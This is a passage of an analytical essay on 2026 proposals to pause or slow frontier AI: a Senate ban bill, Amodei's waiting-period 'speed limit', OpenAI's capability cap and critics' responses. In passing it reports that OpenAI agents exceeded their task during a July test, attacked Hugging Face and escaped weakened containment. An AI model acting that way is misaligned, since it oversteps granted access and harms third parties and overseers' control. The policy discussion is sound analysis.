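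For someone who thinks the chance of survival under Plan C is only 10 per cent, the overall chance is 18.5 per cent. If the same campaign doubled the chance of a pause but destroyed Plan C completely, the overall chance would still rise to 19 per cent. Alexander put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25 per cent and thought a very good version of Plan C had a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution from one side with a lead of six to twelve months. People whose estimates differ that much could disagree about whether to join the campaign even if they expected it to have the same effects.

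Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A will probably fail, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone worried about AI stopped unilaterally. But few would, and he thinks both plans would benefit if a few people left and explained why. He also argues on moral grounds that someone who believes a product might kill everyone needs a very good reason to keep building it, and he does not consider "if I don't, someone else will" good enough.

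Neither side could point to a measurement of the effects of quitting. Mowshowitz thinks it obvious that people who quit while raising the alarm have an effect, and Common Dreams credits Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, and other insiders with heightening concern in September. That is a sympathetic outlet's impression, and news about OpenAI's agents may also have raised concern that month. Nobody has counted how much safety work a company loses when such people leave. The evidence is better for Alexander's warning about companies than for his warning about employees, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally for almost the reason he gives.

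Alexander's third demand applies directly to the Act, because an American ban that holds whatever China does is unilateral stopping by a country. But he directs it at people with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", and Sanders and Casar have the beginnings of a plan, whether or not it is a good one, in export controls and treaty talks.

### Whether demanding a ban helps milder rules

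Demands for a ban could help campaigners for moderate regulation by making their proposals look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by making everyone who fears AI look extreme. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*. In a 2022 study, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, who read about the animal rights or climate movement. Reading about a group with radical tactics, such as property destruction, made participants more supportive of a moderate group, but reading about a group with radical aims did not.

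If that result carries over to AI, a peaceful demand for a ban neither helps nor harms milder rules very much. It may not carry over, because both experiments measured the attitudes of ordinary people, while the fate of an AI bill depends on legislators. In September 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, a moderate advocacy group, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but called for "a more measured approach". The group was using the proposed ban to show its own moderation, as we would expect if demands for a ban help milder proposals. Lori Trahan's stronger draft of the FRONTIER Act followed in November, but it also came after an election and several alarming incidents, so the timing is weak evidence of the proposed ban's influence.

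The campaigners treat regulation and a ban as complementary demands. Control AI has asked British parliamentarians to support binding regulation of the most powerful systems, though it wants much more than that, and more than a hundred had given their support by the end of 2025. If Control AI is right, a politician who acknowledges the danger when supporting a mild law may later support a strict one, much as the governments that agreed to halve CFC production soon agreed to end it. This is the opposite of the claim that regulation legitimises continued development. Britain has passed neither kind of law, so neither view has yet been tested there.

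### What chance the ban had

The Sanders and Casar bill was a more concrete step than the 2023 letter because it was a written measure with sponsors in both houses, but it was not close to passing. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. Its sponsors wanted it to be a priority if Democrats won both houses in November, and the Democrats did win both. Trump could still veto it until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. A treaty also needed his cooperation, and in September he was denouncing a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

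Employees of AI companies endorsed the Act, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Several of the companies' leaders were asking Congress for guardrails at the time, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same month. If the substitution claim is right, such requests should follow a threat of prohibition. OpenAI's call did, but the company had published its federal plan in June, well before Sanders announced the ban, so the threat at most made an existing request more urgent.

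Only one side's account of the companies' private lobbying is available. Casar reported that some of them resisted a pause without an international agreement. They may have sincerely feared China, or they may have wanted to avoid any pause, since no agreement was in sight. A developer that sincerely feared China would have supported the Act's instruction to seek a treaty while opposing its domestic pause. That position would have had few drawbacks for the developer, and the companies' later lobbying is worth checking for it.

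The bill was still in committee in December, and frontier development had not stopped. If either of Sanders's bills passed, a halt would take effect and last until Congress or the new department made rules. Developers would then need regulation to resume, and asking for it could no longer help them avoid a halt.

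## The developers' 2026 proposals to slow AI by law

While Sanders and Casar were drafting a halt, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI began asking for slower development, though not a pause, with the same limits for every company. Both accepted, more plainly than they had in 2023, that a law, or at least a shared standard, should sometimes hold back a model that a company was ready to build.

### From aircraft rules to a slower pace

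In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that it was time to go beyond transparency laws like SB 53. Anthropic had preferred such laws while nobody knew which dangers would appear or how to test for them. By June he thought the risks had arrived, mainly because Mythos was so good at hacking.

He now modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a public agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block its release. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have gone further by requiring companies to get permission in every case.

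The June proposals gave the government no power over training. Amodei thought the strongest systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and need harsher rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet. According to Scientific American, Anthropic also raised the idea of a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development if the leading laboratories took part and could show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down".

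By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their task during a test in July and attacked Hugging Face. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models in the summer's incidents were still in development or testing. Amodei's June proposals were mostly rules about release, which would have applied too late to prevent those incidents.

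In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

He said this did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

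Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Infobae calls this a serious measure, but notes that letting others watch is different from slowing down.

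Developers needed the government's help to agree on a rate of progress, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. The legal risk gives the good-faith explanation a solid basis, since a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown could not safely arrange one with its rivals without that help.

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and said Meta had delayed a model for safety reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). China's Global Times saw a plan to hold back Chinese AI through "technological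 barriers and regulatory monopolies".

President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Stigler's theory suggests that leaders who seek regulation expect to profit from it. A frightened developer could answer that the harm they fear from AI is worse than bankruptcy.

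On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It let the White House say the companies were policing themselves, which might have reduced the pressure for legislation. But Trump had already rejected a slowdown, so there is little reason to think he would have accepted a binding one without the accord.

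### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

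His point about authoritarian states is a good argument against a pause by democracies alone, but a poor one against a pause that includes China. In September he had himself described four levels of possible agreement with China, the highest being a full pause. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries and companies, and presumes he would not. His answer would help show whether the good-faith explanation or its rival is right, because a developer whose only reason not to pause is its competitors should say yes.

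Amodei may think China would never agree, which would at least explain the word "infeasible". The New Indian Express summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The newspaper's writer thinks Amodei assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it by restricting chips. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. On this view, giving Beijing data about incidents would do more to end the sprint than export controls. But the gap between the players also matters in the model, and a laggard far enough behind may have no hope of catching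 up.

The benefits of AI are a reason against any delay, including the one Amodei wants. Slower development, like a pause, postpones new medicines, so in this respect the two differ only in degree.

Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely therefore matters most. thezvi found no explanation of why he holds it or how Anthropic would notice if it were false. In September Amodei had written that researchers understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. His promise to stop is also weaker than Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, under which a failed test could start a pause. Now Anthropic's leaders would first have to change their minds about the whole project.

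### The five principles

In the second essay, Amodei outlines a federal law that would leave states free to go further in most areas and would not protect compliant companies from lawsuits. A company whose model caused a disaster could not defend itself by saying that it had passed every required test, which would limit the legal reassurance that developers could get from regulation. On both points, the outline is stricter than Anthropic's October draft bill seemed to its critics.

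His first principle is that companies should have to assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Independent auditors would check the companies' reports. thezvi supports this but doubts that a legislator could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He thinks Anthropic has already shown the problem by writing one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeping its scaling policy as the real one.

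The next part of Amodei's outline covers testing and auditing. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block training as well as release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This goes well beyond the June essay, in which the government could act only against deployment. The major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, but the outline would let someone other than the company decide what happens after a bad result.

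The third element is the evaluators from the September essay, who would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether staff follow them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and some have published reports about its progress, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. But thezvi writes that, because the laboratories also have intellectual property to protect, they have not given the evaluators everything an employee would see. A law could set the minimum access, which companies decide for themselves under a voluntary commitment.

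The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. AI already helps write the code for its successors, but Amodei called self-improvement with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks existing models cannot do it but later ones may soon be able to.

The final principle, pacing the frontier, would require companies to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. This would turn the idea of a responsible scaling policy into law, as Evan Hubinger had hoped in 2023. Of the five principles, it best fits the good-faith explanation, because it would also bind Anthropic's competitors. It is also the least specific, and its effect would depend on who set the thresholds and how high.

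### How much a waiting period would slow development

The speed limit is the only principle that includes a number. It would bar the use of a new frontier model with much greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. A qualified agency could extend the period considerably. Amodei compared the limit to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself and exempts safety work.

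Researchers could continue with older models during the wait, so how long it delays them depends on how much the new model would have sped up their work. If it would have made research *s* times as fast, the work they do in a wait of *W* days would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model. The wait therefore delays them by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
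|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

The rule barely delays a company when its models are only slightly better assistants, but delays it by nearly the whole wait once they do most of the research. A control rod should work like this. A fixed six-month halt causes the same delay whether or not AI is speeding up its own development.

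However, a waiting period delays each new model by at most its own length. Suppose that only the newest model could build a successor and that doing so took a week. Without a waiting period, there could be 52 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would allow about 17, a 60-day wait five and a 90-day wait almost four. Even four generations a year might be much faster progress than in 2026 if each one were a large improvement. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, made this objection, calling the waiting periods "too fast" and saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

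Yoon is right about the initial figures, but "nothing" is too strong, because the agency could lengthen the wait and the testers could block the next training run. His objection amounts to a concern that officials may be too timid or too slow to use these powers. An agency that needed four months to justify an extension would miss the first 90 days.

A company could also avoid the rule without breaking it. If only a model with much greater capabilities has to wait, a developer could improve its models in several steps, each too small to trigger the wait. The exemption for safety work is another problem, because the same research can make a model both easier to control and more useful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by a software engineer, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between its safety work and its capability work. If a company sold a new model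 during the wait, someone would also have to prevent its rivals from using it to build theirs.

Outsiders would find this hard to check. Amodei had compared an international speed limit to the SALT agreements of the Cold War, but those limited missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Within the United States, the speed limit needs evaluators embedded in each company, who could watch how staff used a new model. Nobody has proposed a convincing way to put American evaluators in Chinese laboratories or Chinese evaluators in American ones.

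Such a rule is a pause in form, and a law would make it a moratorium, but it would halt only one use of one model. The company could go on training other models with its existing tools, so in 2026 the rule would work like ordinary regulation. If AI did most of the research and the agency kept extending the wait, the same rule could stop a company almost completely. Amodei can therefore reject a pause and support this law without contradicting himself, although he is asking for a small pause that an agency could make much larger.

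### OpenAI's limit on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

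In 2023 OpenAI suggested a cap on yearly growth in AI capability, which would still let AI reach any level eventually. Taken literally, the new proposal is a moratorium on AI above a certain intelligence until somebody raises the limit. In that respect it is closer to the Sanders and Casar bill than Amodei's waiting period is. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it.

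But they gave no figure for the limit, and Diario TI notes that they gave governments no specific role and named nobody to check compliance. Amodei wanted the law to decide, while OpenAI proposed standards that the laboratories would share. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) and admitted that it was not a natural position for him. A developer who fears being undercut by rivals should care a lot about enforcement. But OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September, so it may have regarded enforcement as a separate matter.

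OpenAI did propose a unit of measurement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested in November that the industry set limits using *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own scores.

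A model's perplexity score depends on how it divides text into pieces. Suppose two models assign the same passage the same total probability, one in 2^400. If the first divides the passage into 100 pieces and the second into 200, their perplexities are 2^(400/100), or 16, and 2^(400/200), or 4. The second model would look far more capable although it predicted the passage no better. Companies could correct for this by counting characters instead of pieces, but they would still have to agree on which texts to use and keep those texts out of the training data.

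Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. OpenAI's scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A limit based on perplexity alone, like a compute threshold, could let a company make its models much more capable through better reasoning. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale.

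### Critics on both sides

On the day Amodei published his plan, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that it would legitimise continued AI development. They said that approving models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. According to Common Dreams, they feared that AI companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

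The force of this argument depends on who has the burden of proof. When regulators cannot tell whether a model is safe, they will refuse approval if developers must prove safety, and the law will work as a moratorium. They will approve the model if the government must prove danger, in which case Westover and Sheffield are right. Anthropic's October draft bill put the burden on the government. Amodei's outline would block unsafe models but leaves open who has the burden of proof, although his thresholds would require companies to provide some evidence before they advanced.

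Casar objected, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Charlie Bullock liked much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its proposals.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, quotes him arguing that the rules would create fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb, and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The second objection matters only if the law covers such models. Amodei was writing about frontier legislation, and in June he had wanted mandatory testing only above a compute threshold, which a business adapting a small model would never reach. Sacks has a better case if the law counts every customised copy of a frontier model as a new model.

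The waiting period would protect large laboratories less than Sacks suggests, because it would mainly delay companies rather than add to their expenses. Anthropic applies its own 14-day rule only to a model that advances the frontier. Under a law drafted the same way, the leading company would have to wait, but a challenger whose model only caught up would not. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would wait and the leader would probably keep its lead. Whether the compute thresholds of 2023 helped or hurt the leader also depended on how they were drafted.

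Rivals not covered by the law would gain most. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September that leading open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If research with a new model went twice as fast, three 90-day waits would set the leaders back 135 days, which is more than four months. The speed limit alone would therefore threaten the position of the companies asking for it, though it might not if combined with export controls and measures against distillation, which Amodei also supports. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held" but also sees a commercial conflict of interest. That conflict is more apparent in the whole package of measures than in the speed limit alone.

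AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* complains that the companies behind the summer's incidents wrote most of the proposed remedies, and that these add legal and compliance costs without addressing the engineering mistakes. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safety systems for the test in which its agents escaped. The complaint is fair when applied to general duties such as audits and incident reports, but less fair when applied to giving evaluators access to the training process, because they might have noticed how weak the containment was.

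Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. But in June Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic had itself faced an export order that took a model off the market. Protections that keep a hostile president from abusing the power to switch off AI also make that power slower to use in an emergency. National Review's correspondent reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

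### Whether the voluntary delays show good faith

Anthropic can answer that its proposals would bind Anthropic too, and that it has already slowed some of its own work. It moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would help the company protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. According to Digi24, Anthropic also delayed using a new model internally and planned to move another 100 employees to alignment, security and safeguards. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

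Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay cost Anthropic so much. No outsider saw the training run's original date or can check the new one. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the essay five weeks later presented old news as leadership. The company meanwhile released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

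The prospectus is also evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because false statements in it could bring legal penalties. Even the blogger accepts that the company changed something. Product releases are weaker evidence against its sincerity than the blogger thinks, since Amodei never promised to stop them in September. The harder problem is that six weeks is too short to tell whether the company would accept a long slowdown or just wants credit for a short one.

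These delays also weaken the developers' frequent claim that no company can slow down alone, since two of them did so for a few weeks and remained at the frontier. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes building on such delays. A laboratory would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others did not follow. This pause would be easier to start than a coordinated one because the company could define it in terms of its own teams. Irving was answering Scott Alexander's argument against stopping unilaterally, and his version avoids the worst drawback Alexander identified, since the careful people would keep their jobs and influence. Anthropic's delay resembled the plan in some respects, but it did not depend on what its competitors did.

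Pressure for a stricter measure also came from inside the companies. According to Ya Libnan, Axios reported in November that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting. The delays may have been partly a response to this pressure.

### The position in December 2026

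The stricter measures on offer were the Sanders and Casar ban, still in committee, and the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend individual models. A general halt was unlikely while Trump could veto it, but the outlook for legislation had improved. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Democratic leaders had joined calls for a bill and would control both chambers from January, although the White House might resist. Developers would have had a reason to act in late November whether they wanted to replace a ban with something milder or had waited years for a Congress willing to pass any AI law.

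In Amodei's case, the order of events fits the second reading somewhat better. He asked for mandatory tests in June, before Sanders and Casar announced their ban, and his requests became stricter as the dangers grew. The first reading is still possible, because worried voters were pushing Congress during the same months.

By December, Amodei publicly supported a law that could block training, and Altman a limit on intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft told Axios there was "no path forward without regulation", but none of the four asked for a general halt.

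Their lobbying is harder to match with these requests. OpenAI did change its position in September, when it dropped its opposition to four Californian bills, two of which the governor signed, according to AI Central. Anthropic's record in Congress was still the October draft, which contained no waiting period. Amodei's second essay supports three named bills, but thezvi lists them as measures to restrain China. They would restrict Anthropic's foreign rivals and not Anthropic, so supporting them does not show whether it accepts limits on itself.

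Congress had passed none of the developers' proposals. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Axios reported "no new laws, no real enforcement". The requests for regulation had therefore not yet produced a law in place of a ban, though they had given a detailed alternative to legislators who preferred a slowdown to a halt. Two companies had slowed development by a few weeks, and Google had introduced four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's postponed training run was due to start in January, when the new Congress would meet.
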